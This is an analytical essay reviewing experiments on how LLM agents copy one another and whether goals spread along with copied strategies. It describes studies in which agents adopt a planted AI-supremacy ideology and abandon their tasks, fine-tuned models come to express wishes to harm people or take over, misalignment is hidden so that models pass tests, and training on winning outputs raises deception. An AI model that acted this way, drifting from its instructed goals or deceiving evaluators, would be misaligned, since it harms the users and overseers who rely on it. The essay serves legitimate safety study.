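The search programs fit a statistical model of the map to everything they and their neighbours have observed, then choose the next point with a formula that weighs its expected payoff against the estimate's uncertainty. The language models copied more than people did, but their copying was much less closely related to what they earned. He and colleagues interpret this as mostly imitation of positions, with little regard for payoff.

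The correlation is weak evidence about motives, because it uses the copier's own payoff and leaves out the payoff of the neighbour it copied. If every agent always copied its richest neighbour, all agents would copy about equally often, so the correlation between copying and earnings could be close to zero. The correlation can also be high when agents aren't choosing whom to copy by payoff. When a group finds the peak and stays there, each agent is within three units of a neighbour's last choice, so every round counts as copying and earns a high payoff. The search programs stay put once they have seen a payoff of 100, which probably accounts for part of their high correlation.

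The agents' starting positions also affected the results. Under the default prompt, the agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. An agent therefore learned nothing new from its neighbours' first moves, and it counted as a copier if it simply stayed near the centre in the second round. Adding one sentence that told agents to choose their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points and the correlation from 0.25 to 0.42, with the same model and the same later instructions. Some of the gap between the default agents and people therefore comes from the agents' shared starting point rather than from indifference to payoffs. The human figures also come from different maps.

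A better test would compare the payoff of the neighbour an agent moved towards with the payoffs of the two it passed over. Others could try this with the data that He and colleagues have published. Even a clear preference for richer neighbours could have a cause other than payoff, such as agents following whichever neighbour moves least. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to alter the payoffs that agents see and check whether their copying changes accordingly.

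### Good copies and a narrower search

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques looked more directly at the quality of what agents copy. In the first experiment in *From Solo to Social Learning*, a bandit task, ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs varied around it. Before choosing, an agent could look up one peer's previous choice and the payoff from it. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for thinking about whom to look up, looking and choosing, and it earned nothing if it ran out before choosing.

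The researchers first checked that agents could earn more by watching peers. They wrote a simple algorithm that favours options that have given high payoffs or that it has rarely tried. A second version used the same principle to decide whether to look at a peer, and which one. Over 100 rounds, the second version earned about 26 units more per agent than the first, which worked alone.

The language models did not get this benefit. With access to peers, total earnings rose by 1.5 percent for Qwen3-14B and 4 percent for Ministral-3-14B, and fell by 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, but all three changes could have been due to chance. The researchers also found no reliable difference when they compared groups that had used equal numbers of tokens. The clearest result was that GPT-OSS-20B earned about half as much per token when it could observe others.

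GPT-OSS-20B agents usually copied better options than they had found themselves, so poor choices of what to copy were not the problem, at least for this model. In 93.2 percent of the rounds in which an agent used a copied option after finding at least one by itself, the copied option had a higher average payoff than the best one the agent had found alone.

An agent could reach a figure like that without preferring peers with high payoffs. Its peers have already discarded the options with low payoffs, so even a peer chosen at random is usually doing something worthwhile. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, describe this effect in a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize. Entrants wrote strategies for when simulated agents should try something new, observe others or use what they already knew. The best strategies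 relied almost entirely on copying. Copying helped even when it provided no information about payoffs, because others were already performing the best behaviour they knew.

In the bandit task, groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents with access to peers searched too little. They settled on a few good options and tried far fewer of the rest than isolated agents did. Qwen3-14B agents with access to peers had a different problem. They sometimes deliberated so long that they ran out of tokens, and they completed a choice in only 81 percent of rounds, compared with 98 percent when working alone.

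Jha and colleagues tried to repair both faults. In one variant they reserved half of each agent's tokens for making the choice, and Qwen3-14B's completion rate rose by almost 20 percentage points. In another, on a random 15 percent of turns, they barred agents from looking at peers and made them try an option they had neither used nor seen, which widened the search. But when the researchers applied the same changes to isolated agents, neither gave the groups with access to peers a reliable advantage over them.

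Narrow search does not always lower earnings. In another version with an effectively unlimited number of options, all three models made fewer discoveries of their own when they could watch others, yet GPT-OSS-20B's average earnings rose. This gain almost disappeared when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds, and disappeared completely when they changed every ten.

### Why copying pays only while others explore

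The anthropologist Alan Rogers explained in 1988 why this happens. Copying saves an individual the work of finding things out, but somebody has to do that work. As copiers become more common, they copy each other more often, and what they copy is more often out of date.

For example, suppose each translator agent can spend $20 a day searching for a method that works with current customers. The method brings in $80, so a searcher keeps $60. Copiers pay nothing and use the method that a randomly chosen agent used the day before. Every night there is a 10 percent chance that customers' demands change, which makes all existing methods worthless.

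Let q be the share of copiers and W the average chance that a copied method works. It works if demand has not changed and the copied agent had a working method yesterday. That agent was a searcher with probability 1 − q, in which case its method certainly worked. Otherwise it was a copier, whose method worked with probability W. So

W = 0.9 × [(1 − q) + qW], which gives W = 0.9(1 − q)/(1 − 0.9q).

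The first copier has a 90 percent chance of getting a working method and earns $72 on average, $12 more than a searcher, so other agents have good reason to copy too. Once two thirds of the agents copy, W has fallen to 0.75 and copiers earn $60, the same as searchers, so no one else has a reason to switch. Everyone then earns what they would have earned if nobody could copy. If 90 percent copied, the copiers would earn only $38.

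Rogers's copiers choose at random whom to copy. If they could see payoffs, they could copy an agent whose method worked yesterday, and they would earn $72 as long as at least one searcher remained. Payoff bias therefore makes copying work much better, but it also removes the point at which searchers stop gaining by switching to copying. Every searcher, including the last, would earn $12 more by switching. If the last one does switch, everybody's income drops to zero the next time demand changes.

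Copying errors can take the place of deliberate search. In the tournament that Rendell and colleagues analysed, copiers sometimes acquired a different behaviour from the one they had observed, and these errors were an important source of new behaviour. When the researchers removed the errors, populations that copied more had lower average payoffs. An AI agent that copies a text file makes no errors, as in the condition where heavy copying lowered average payoffs. Rewording the file or deliberately improving it would restore some novelty.

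### Copying skills that agents can improve

Jha and colleagues tested deliberate improvement in their second experiment, where agents could rewrite skill files as well as copy them. The tasks came from IFBench, a benchmark in which an answer must meet several conditions that a program can check. The agents ran either GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash, in groups of five. For each model, six groups had access to peers and six did not. Over 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its skills, re-test one, leave its collection alone or, if it had access to peers, copy the skill a peer had just used. It then chose any skill in its collection for the next task. The researchers measured the skills on 200 tasks that the agents never saw in training.

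At equal token cost, groups with access to peers scored 0.14 percentage points higher than isolated agents for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points higher for GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference is statistically significant. With access to peers, GLM-5.3-Flash was about 1.3 points more accurate on average over the course of learning, but the isolated agents had roughly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer tokens for learning when it had access to peers. The researchers caution that part of this saving comes from the experiment's design, because a newly revised skill had to go through 100 test tasks and a copied one did not.

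GPT-OSS-120B looked at peers in 36 percent of rounds and GLM-5.3-Flash in 8 percent, mostly early on. To test whether early copying explained GLM-5.3-Flash's faster start, the researchers gave each agent exactly four observations, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. GLM-5.3-Flash's final accuracy was 2.4 points higher when the observations were spread out. Waiting gave peers time to produce skills worth copying. On the spread-out schedule, 96 percent of copied skills differed from the file every agent started with, compared with 79 percent on the early schedule.

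Agents did build on each other's work. By the end, 83 percent of the skills in use among GPT-OSS-120B agents, and 57 percent among GLM-5.3-Flash agents, had a history in which one agent copied another's revised skill and somebody then revised it again. But most of that work went into the descendants of very few originals. Jha and colleagues traced each final skill back to the first revision of the shared starting file and counted the separate lineages among a group's five agents:

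| Model | Lineages without copying | Lineages with copying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.83 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 2.33 |

With copying, the group's skills came from fewer separate starting points. Skills from the same lineage can still differ, and the average skill had gone through almost the same number of revisions with and without copying. Anything else the first author of a winning lineage wrote into the file could spread to the whole group, unless later revisions changed or removed it.

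Another computer tournament, in which simulated agents could improve behaviours as well as copy them, had a similar result. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports that payoffs rose as agents converged on a small number of successful variants, but that agents generally did not benefit from making improvements themselves. Agents that simply copied did well once others were making many improvements. This resembles Rogers's problem, except that the copiers rely on others to improve behaviours rather than to search for them.

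### Did the agents favour successful peers?

Both models in the skill-file experiment preferred the peers at the top of the list they were shown, both early and late in the run. These peers were no better than the others. The first peer's training score averaged 0.1 points below the others' for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.5 points below for GLM-5.3-Flash, both within the margin of error. Jha and colleagues kept the list in the same order throughout, so they can't tell whether the agents favoured the position or the particular peers in it.

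The agents learned a peer's score only after deciding to look at that peer, so success could guide that decision only through what they remembered from earlier rounds. Their choices therefore don't show that they ignored success. Payoffs could guide them more easily afterwards, when they chose which skill in their collection to use and could see training scores. The experiment is better evidence about attention than about payoff bias. If agents mostly look at whoever is listed first, the order of a directory can determine whose skill spreads before any agent compares payoffs, and an operator who shuffles the list changes which skills are selected.

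Training scores also overstated the agents' improvement. Among GPT-OSS-120B agents with access to peers, the share of conditions met rose by 9 percentage points on the training tasks but by only 2 on new ones. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the increases were 14 and 8 points. The agents had tighter token limits in training, so the training and new-task results are not strictly comparable. Still, some of the gap is expected when agents reuse the same 100 tasks to select the best skills, since a skill can score well on those tasks partly by luck.

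Choosing peers by score would not necessarily have helped much. The researchers also ran groups in which a simple algorithm made the copying decisions, and found no clear advantage to choosing sources by their past scores rather than at random. Copying may have caused this by making the peers' scores similar. Under the score-based algorithm, the scores of the available peers typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Both methods ended within about a point of the accuracy of agents that searched alone, while using 76 to 78 percent fewer tokens for learning. A fixed rule for when to copy was therefore enough to produce these savings.

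### What stronger models do with information from peers

All of these experiments used small or inexpensive open-weight models. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 models, including some of the most capable available. Each group consisted of five copies of one model. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test only a limited number of inputs for each. Its score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned that a shared message board was available but did not describe the other agents or suggest cooperation.

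Three models gained substantially from the board when all five agents had the same eight functions and could test eight inputs for each. Google's Argon 4 improved from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and an agent that always answers zero gets 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. The other models gained little or nothing, and some hardly posted. A model's strength alone did not determine how much it gained. Working alone, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did almost as well as Argon 4, but with the board its agents mostly solved the problem by themselves and then posted a summary.

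The gains came from pooling evidence. If five agents each test eight inputs of the same function and share what they find, they have up to 40 results between them. Argon 4's agents did even better by planning who would test what. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold their queries until the first results were in. The agents in the skill-file experiment had much less evidence to share because all five trained on the same 100 tasks. An agent that copied a skill benefited from a peer's work on it but got no new data. Apart from any difference between the models, this could explain much of the contrast between the two results.

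Sol and Astra also seemed to respond to how relevant their peers' information was. With 16 tests per function, Sol's agents posted about equally often before reading any messages, whether or not their tasks overlapped. After reading one, they posted about 32 more messages per run if all their functions were the same and about eight more if none were. One agent compared its results with a peer's, reported that the values did not match and finished the job alone. Need also mattered, though less regularly. Sol and Astra gained most with eight or 16 tests per function. With 32, the gains largely disappeared. With only four, the agents often exchanged general requests for advice without noticing that they had the same functions.

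Eichhorn and colleagues also removed the board and left a note in a shared folder that the instructions never mentioned. In the note, a fictitious agent asked others to share their data. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run where they had four or eight tests per function. Some Fable 5.1 agents judged the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. Agents running the smaller GPT-6 Luna never replied, although nearly all of them found the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to make contact.

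This result makes it harder to assume that language-model agents are bad at learning from each other, as the results from weaker models suggested. It is weak evidence on whether strong models copy richer agents. The agents could not see their peers' scores, and each group consisted of identical models with identical budgets, so no agent stood out as more successful or better equipped. Posting and reading also carried no penalty, whereas agents in a market would have reasons to keep a profitable method secret or to mislead anyone trying to copy it.

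## Whether a copied strategy brings a goal with it

A translation agent copies a richer peer to serve a goal it already has. If that goal is to translate well, the agent has good reason to copy the peer's quick replies but not its instruction to rent computing power. If agents generally copied this way, rich agents would spread their methods without spreading their goals.

### Why an agent would keep its own goal

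The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard argument that agents would guard their goals. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that an agent judges every action by its present goal, including the action of changing that goal. Changing it is usually a terrible choice, because everything the agent does afterwards will serve some other end. In one example from the talk, a book-loving agent takes a suggestion from an arsonist and ends up burning books. A capable agent would foresee this, so it would work out exactly what its goal is and guard it.

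Omohundro allows a few exceptions, most of them obscure, such as a goal that refers to how the agent stores it. A more relevant one, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is that an agent that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. Agents that copy by payoff are mostly poor ones copying richer ones. But a poor agent can usually do better by copying a richer peer's method and spending the proceeds on its own goal. Replacing its goal with the peer's makes sense only if having that goal is itself what earns money, for example because customers check an agent's goals before hiring it.

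Omohundro also holds that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather money and computing power, which makes the argument less reassuring. A translator could therefore copy a peer's hoarding only to serve its own goal of translating well. It would stop renting computers once extra ones no longer improved its translations, while a translator that had adopted the peer's goal would keep renting them.

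The argument also fits current agents imperfectly. Omohundro had in mind a system that knows its goal and inspects every change to itself. In a language-model agent, the goal is often a sentence or two in the same file as the methods, and a person or a program may do the copying without asking the agent.

### The transfer share and the Price equation

The transfer share, h, is the fraction of copying events in which the goal comes along with the strategy. Suppose 30 percent of agents have a resource-acquiring disposition, and each of them is copied 1.5 times as often as an agent without it. In one round, every agent copies one peer's strategy. The agents without the disposition have a combined weight of 0.7, and those with it have 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, so they supply 0.45/1.15, or 39 percent, of the copied strategies.

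If the goal is always copied with the strategy (h = 1), 39 percent of agents have the disposition after the round. If it is copied half the time, half the copiers adopt the copied peer's goal and the rest keep their own, so the share is 0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 30, or about 35 percent. If it is never copied, the share stays at 30 percent, even though every agent now has a new strategy.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two processes at work here. Let z be 1 for an agent with the disposition and 0 for an agent without it, so that the average, z̄, is the disposition's share. Let w be the relative number of times that others copy an agent, with average w̄, and let Δz be the difference between a copier's z after copying and the z of the agent it copied. Then

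Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The change in the share of agents with the disposition equals a selection term plus a transmission term. The selection term depends on the covariance between having the disposition and attracting copiers. The transmission term measures how copiers differ from the agents they copied.

In the example, w̄ is 1.15 and the covariance is 0.45 − 0.30 × 1.15 = 0.105. The selection term is therefore 0.105/1.15, or 9.1 percentage points, whatever the value of h. At h = 1 the transmission term is zero. At h = 0.5 it is −4.6 points, and at h = 0 it cancels the selection term completely. For this kind of copying, the equation reduces to

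Δz̄ = h × Cov(w, z)/w̄.

The covariance can be positive even if the disposition itself earns no money. Suppose that only quick replies raise income and that agents copy quick repliers twice as often as slow ones. If 80 percent of the agents with the disposition reply quickly and only 20 percent of the others do, the average weights are 1.8 and 1.2. Agents with the disposition then attract 1.5 times as many copiers, as before, but only because they tend to reply quickly. As a correlated trait, the disposition spreads if copiers take the whole prompt, but its frequency stays the same if they take only the quick replies. Copying only the quick replies also weakens the association for later rounds, because it produces quick repliers without the disposition.

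The short formula assumes that agents lose a goal as easily as they gain one. Agents that paste a peer's instructions below their own and never delete anything would not fit this assumption. With h = 1, the share of agents with the disposition would rise from 30 to 57 percent in one round, and it would reach 51 percent even if agents ignored payoffs. Most of the rise comes from the transmission term, so a goal can spread through a population without selection.

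### Observed actions

An agent that sees only what a peer did has to guess why. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents continue somebody else's behaviour when it conflicts with their own instructions. The agents managed a simulated hedge fund and were instructed in their system prompt to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to favour environmentally friendly companies. Over 30 steps of this pressure, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, abandoned the profit goal.

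The researchers then gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further from the goal in the system prompt, which was still to maximise profit. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to that goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

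This is a harder test than watching a neighbour, because the model received the weaker agent's record in place of its own history. Some of the drift also looks more like inertia than a new goal. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, many models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count that as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but an agent that buys for profit doesn't seem to have adopted the environmental goal. In a second setting, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over a record made under pressure.

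AI agents have copied one another's habits outside the laboratory. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits of 1,201 user accounts that AI agents had created on a small public wiki. The agents were taking a timed test run by OpenAI and used the wiki to share questions and answers. They copied where to write, what to call themselves and how to phrase things, roughly in proportion to how often they could see each choice. If six of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about one in five newcomers put it in theirs.

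Newcomers to the wiki followed what was visible rather than what was successful. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, one that filled ten lines of the recent-changes list was eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as one that filled a single line. The record can't show whether goals spread, because all these agents arrived with the same test to pass. But existing habits did make copying less complete. Agents that saw only the lower-case "confirmed" on a page still wrote it in capitals 14 percent of the time. With a term coined on the wiki, for which newcomers had no habit, they departed from the form they saw 5 percent of the time. Goals may work the same way, so an agent without a firm goal may take on a peer's more easily.

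### Skill files and system prompts

Text can state a goal outright, so the copier doesn't have to infer it. A skill file mostly describes how to do something, and a procedure for checking names has no obvious goal. But a skill file can also include an instruction to secure spare computing power before starting a job. An agent would then gather resources whenever it used that skill, and might stop when it switched to another. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, agents copied and revised each other's skill files, but each kept its own reward by design, so the experiment couldn't show whether copying a skill also transferred a goal.

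In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) show that agents can pick up goals from text. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a system prompt with an ideology and an urge to spread it. That agent could only send messages. At the end, a language model read each agent's memory file, and an agent counted as converted only if its file clearly advocated the ideology.

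Benign causes, such as the welfare of whales, spread among most of the models tested. The cause of AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In some runs, converted agents dropped their coding work to pursue the new cause, which is stronger evidence that their goals had changed than anything they wrote. Agents without a task or identity of their own were easier to convert, and a short warning in the system prompt protected agents almost completely.

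These results show that goals can spread through text, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had evolved their starting prompts over many generations to be persuasive. The agents that adopted the goals also had no payoffs to compare, so they weren't imitating success. A rich agent's prompt would be less persuasive, since its author wrote it to earn money, but an agent that copies successful strategies would be actively looking for it.

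Whether replacing an agent's system prompt also replaces its goal depends on the model too. In another of their experiments, Menon and colleagues had an agent trade for profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions while leaving its history in place. GPT models and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, whereas the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. A translator agent that installs a rich peer's prompt but keeps its own memory could therefore end up with the peer's instructions and its old goal, at least for a while.

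### What the arithmetic market shows

In their market experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues copied whole prompts, so the results can show what else is copied along with a strategy. The twenty agents in each run started with rewordings of a two-sentence prompt that described an assistant for an arithmetic service and told it to submit its answer with a tool. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it by asking the model to rewrite a profitable survivor's prompt "with variation". The request allowed the model to add or remove instructions and did not mention money, accuracy or tokens.

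Agents started with 1,000 units of currency. They broke even at 80 percent accuracy in the market that fined mistakes, and at 100 tokens per answer in the market that charged for tokens. The first prompts fell far short of both marks, so the average agent started out losing more than 200 units a round in either market. The averages over ten runs of each version were:

| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original lineages left, out of 20 | Agents in the largest lineage |
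|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Control, no payments | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the control, two agents were replaced at random each round, about as many as went bankrupt in the token market and more than in the market with fines. Chance alone eliminated about 13 of the control's 20 original lineages, so the loss of lineages is not in itself a sign of selection. The token market lost many more lineages, and its agents finished 57 points less accurate than the control's and used less than half as many tokens. In the market with fines, agents finished reliably more accurate than the control's, but the difference in token use could have been due to chance.

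Agents that used more tokens were more accurate in all three versions. The correlation was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the control, where payments played no part. In the token market, the number of copies an agent left depended on its token use, so selection also changed accuracy, which covaried with token use. Selection was still under way in the last round, when the average agent used 160 tokens per answer and was still losing 60 units.

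The prompts that survived in the token market included "Do not write a single word", "Silence is mandatory" and "You exist only to compute and submit". Those that survived in the market with fines included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed".

The experiment shows that an unrewarded behaviour spread, but not that a goal did. No agent showed any sign of trying to get sums wrong. "You exist only to compute and submit" reads like a statement of purpose, but every agent did the same kind of sum throughout. Testing whether silence had become a goal would require moving these agents to a job where silence gets in the way of the work.

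The experiment also doesn't show how much an agent would copy if it could choose what to copy. Each new agent received a complete prompt, changed only by rewording, so the design set the transfer share for instructions close to 1. The researchers used only one model and one kind of task, and they had adjusted some settings in a pilot.

### Subliminal learning

A developer can also train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can copy a goal along with a skill, even when the outputs are only numbers or computer code. They called the effect subliminal learning.

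*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats part of it. The experimenter gives the teacher a trait, for example by prompting it to love owls, and has it continue sequences of numbers. A filter removes any answers that refer to the trait. The student, which starts as a copy of the teacher's underlying model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted model. Cloud and colleagues reported that misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what developers and users want, can transfer in the same way, and that transfer also occurs through code and written reasoning.

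The replication worked for Qwen2.5-7B, but not for every trait. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, students named Trump in about 78 percent of their answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for the controls. But students of teachers prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that Llama-3 students also barely changed, even though the numbers contained enough information about the trait for a search method to approximately reconstruct the teacher's prompt.

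Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. They explain that when a student and teacher start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student picks up other traits too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a student can trace a pattern back to the trait behind it only if its internal structure matches the teacher's. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy passed some of this ability to a student based on the same model through answers to unrelated questions. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control.

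Newer results suggest that a shared base model helps a student pick up its teacher's preferences but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models that shared some parts of their history and not others. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any control student had. Among those students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 percent of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Most of these cross-model effects were tiny, but a few were large.

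Transfer between different models was more consistent, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs, when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word. Developers often train small models on large ones this way, but an agent copying a competitor would rarely have access to those probabilities.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia even when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

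A student can acquire something other than a preference from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated images as more similar to the teacher's topic, whether the teacher loved it, hated it or merely thought about it. Their answers, however, did reflect the teacher's attitude. Students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students of teachers that hated it.

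A preference for a favourite animal is very different from a drive to accumulate computing power, and Tang and colleagues note that other traits and larger models may behave differently. Still, agents in a marketplace often run the same commercial model and differ only in their prompts, and subliminal learning works best under those conditions. Training a copy on the richest agent's outputs could move part of that agent's prompt into the copy's weights, where nobody can read it.

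### Training on a narrow habit

Training can also produce a goal that the copied agent never had. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. An agent that trains on a profitable but shady trick might likewise acquire new goals along with the trick, even if the agent it copied had ordinary goals. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term.

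Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned with insecure code in both runs. Three other models did so in one of the two runs. The effect also depends on the training material. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

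Such percentages don't compare well across studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or the threshold changes. It also notes that researchers still disagree about what causes the misalignment. Some think the training strengthens a misaligned character already latent in the model, while others point to the intent implied by the examples or to the training process itself.

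Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appears late in training. On average, models had learned 93 percent of the task before their alignment measurably worsened. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early preserved at least 90 percent of the skill and avoided the misalignment. The transfer share in training on outputs therefore depends partly on when training stops. A copier that stops once it has the profitable skill may avoid most of what would otherwise come with it.

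### Training on what wins

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to testing payoff-biased copying through training. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred, so in effect it imitated its own most successful outputs. A second method also trained it to predict what the readers thought of both versions.

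In a direct comparison, the untrained and trained models would each win 50 percent of the time if training made no difference. These are the results for the second method, with GPT-4o judging which messages were false or misleading:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
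| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Falsehood usually increased along with success, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more readers. The increases were large in relative terms (disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled) but small in absolute terms. The paper's summary makes the trade-off in sales look steeper than it was by pairing a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 14 percent rise came from a different training method, which had a smaller sales gain. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent.

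Like the arithmetic market, this experiment measures behaviour. Simulated readers may have liked some of the false claims themselves, such as an invented detail about the material of a smartwatch cover. If so, the falsehoods helped the models get chosen. El and Zou did not test whether the trained models wanted to deceive anyone, or whether they became less honest when no audience was choosing between them.

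### Whole weights

Copying all of a model's weights also copies any goals its training produced, so the transfer share for those goals is 1 by definition. A goal that exists only in the model's prompt or memory is not transferred unless the copier takes that text too.

Omohundro's argument is also strongest here. An agent that cared about its goal would refuse to swap its weights for a stranger's, since hardly any of the original agent would remain to benefit. An operator who wants a more profitable agent has no such reason to refuse, and may be unable to check what else comes with the weights they buy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that some treatments for emergent misalignment hide it, so that the models pass standard tests and misbehave only in certain contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that those contexts can include harmless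 prompts, although the treatments studied also made the misbehaviour rarer.

### Where goal transfer is shown, plausible or doubtful

| What the agent copies | Does the peer's goal come too? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions | Doubtful. Some models continue a drifting record as if it were their own, but none has been shown to infer a richer peer's goal and adopt it. |
| A skill file | Plausible. Agents can take up goals from text, but the skill-file experiment did not test for this. |
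| A system prompt that states a goal | Shown for several models. Others keep acting on their old goal if their history stays in place. |
| A peer's outputs, through training | Shown for simple preferences and some misaligned behaviour when both models have the same base. Doubtful for most pairs with different bases, unless the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. |
| Whole weights | Certain for goals that training produced. Goals stated only in a prompt stay behind. |

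None of these experiments tested whether agents that copy a peer for its wealth also adopt a goal of acquiring resources. The most likely way for such a goal to spread is through a whole system prompt, which is easy to copy and can state the goal in plain words. This route is also the easiest to block, since an agent or its operator can read the prompt and delete the goal, such as a sentence about renting computers.

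## Which dispositions spread when private gain conflicts with the common good

Copying rich peers can spread the goal of acquiring resources only if agents with that goal tend to be rich. That depends partly on how agents measure success and partly on the rules they work under.

### When success means owning more

Suppose two translators each earn $80 a day. The first spends $20 of it on a second check of every text, and the second saves it all. After 30 days the first has $1,800 and the second has $2,400. An agent that ranks its peers by bank balance copies the second translator, although the first makes fewer errors.

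Hoarding a resource raises an agent's rank only if the ranking measures that resource. For example, an AI translator that pays rent on idle computers falls in a ranking by bank balance but rises in a ranking by computing power.

Counting copies has an even more direct effect. If one agent in a hundred launches nine copies of itself, ten of the 109 agents run its prompt. The prompt then ranks higher by number of users, and an agent that picks a peer at random is about nine times as likely as before to encounter it, even before anyone compares earnings.

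### Getting ahead by hurting a rival

An agent can raise its payoff relative to a peer's by earning more or by making the peer earn less. Copying rules based only on the difference in payoffs don't distinguish between the two. The economists Mark Schaffer and Fernando Vega-Redondo worked out how this affects a market.

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they make, and each unit costs 10 to produce. At first each firm makes 30 units. Neither can do better on its own, because any other output would earn it less than 900 against a rival that makes 30. Then firm A, by mistake or as an experiment, raises its output to 45:

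| A makes | B makes | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

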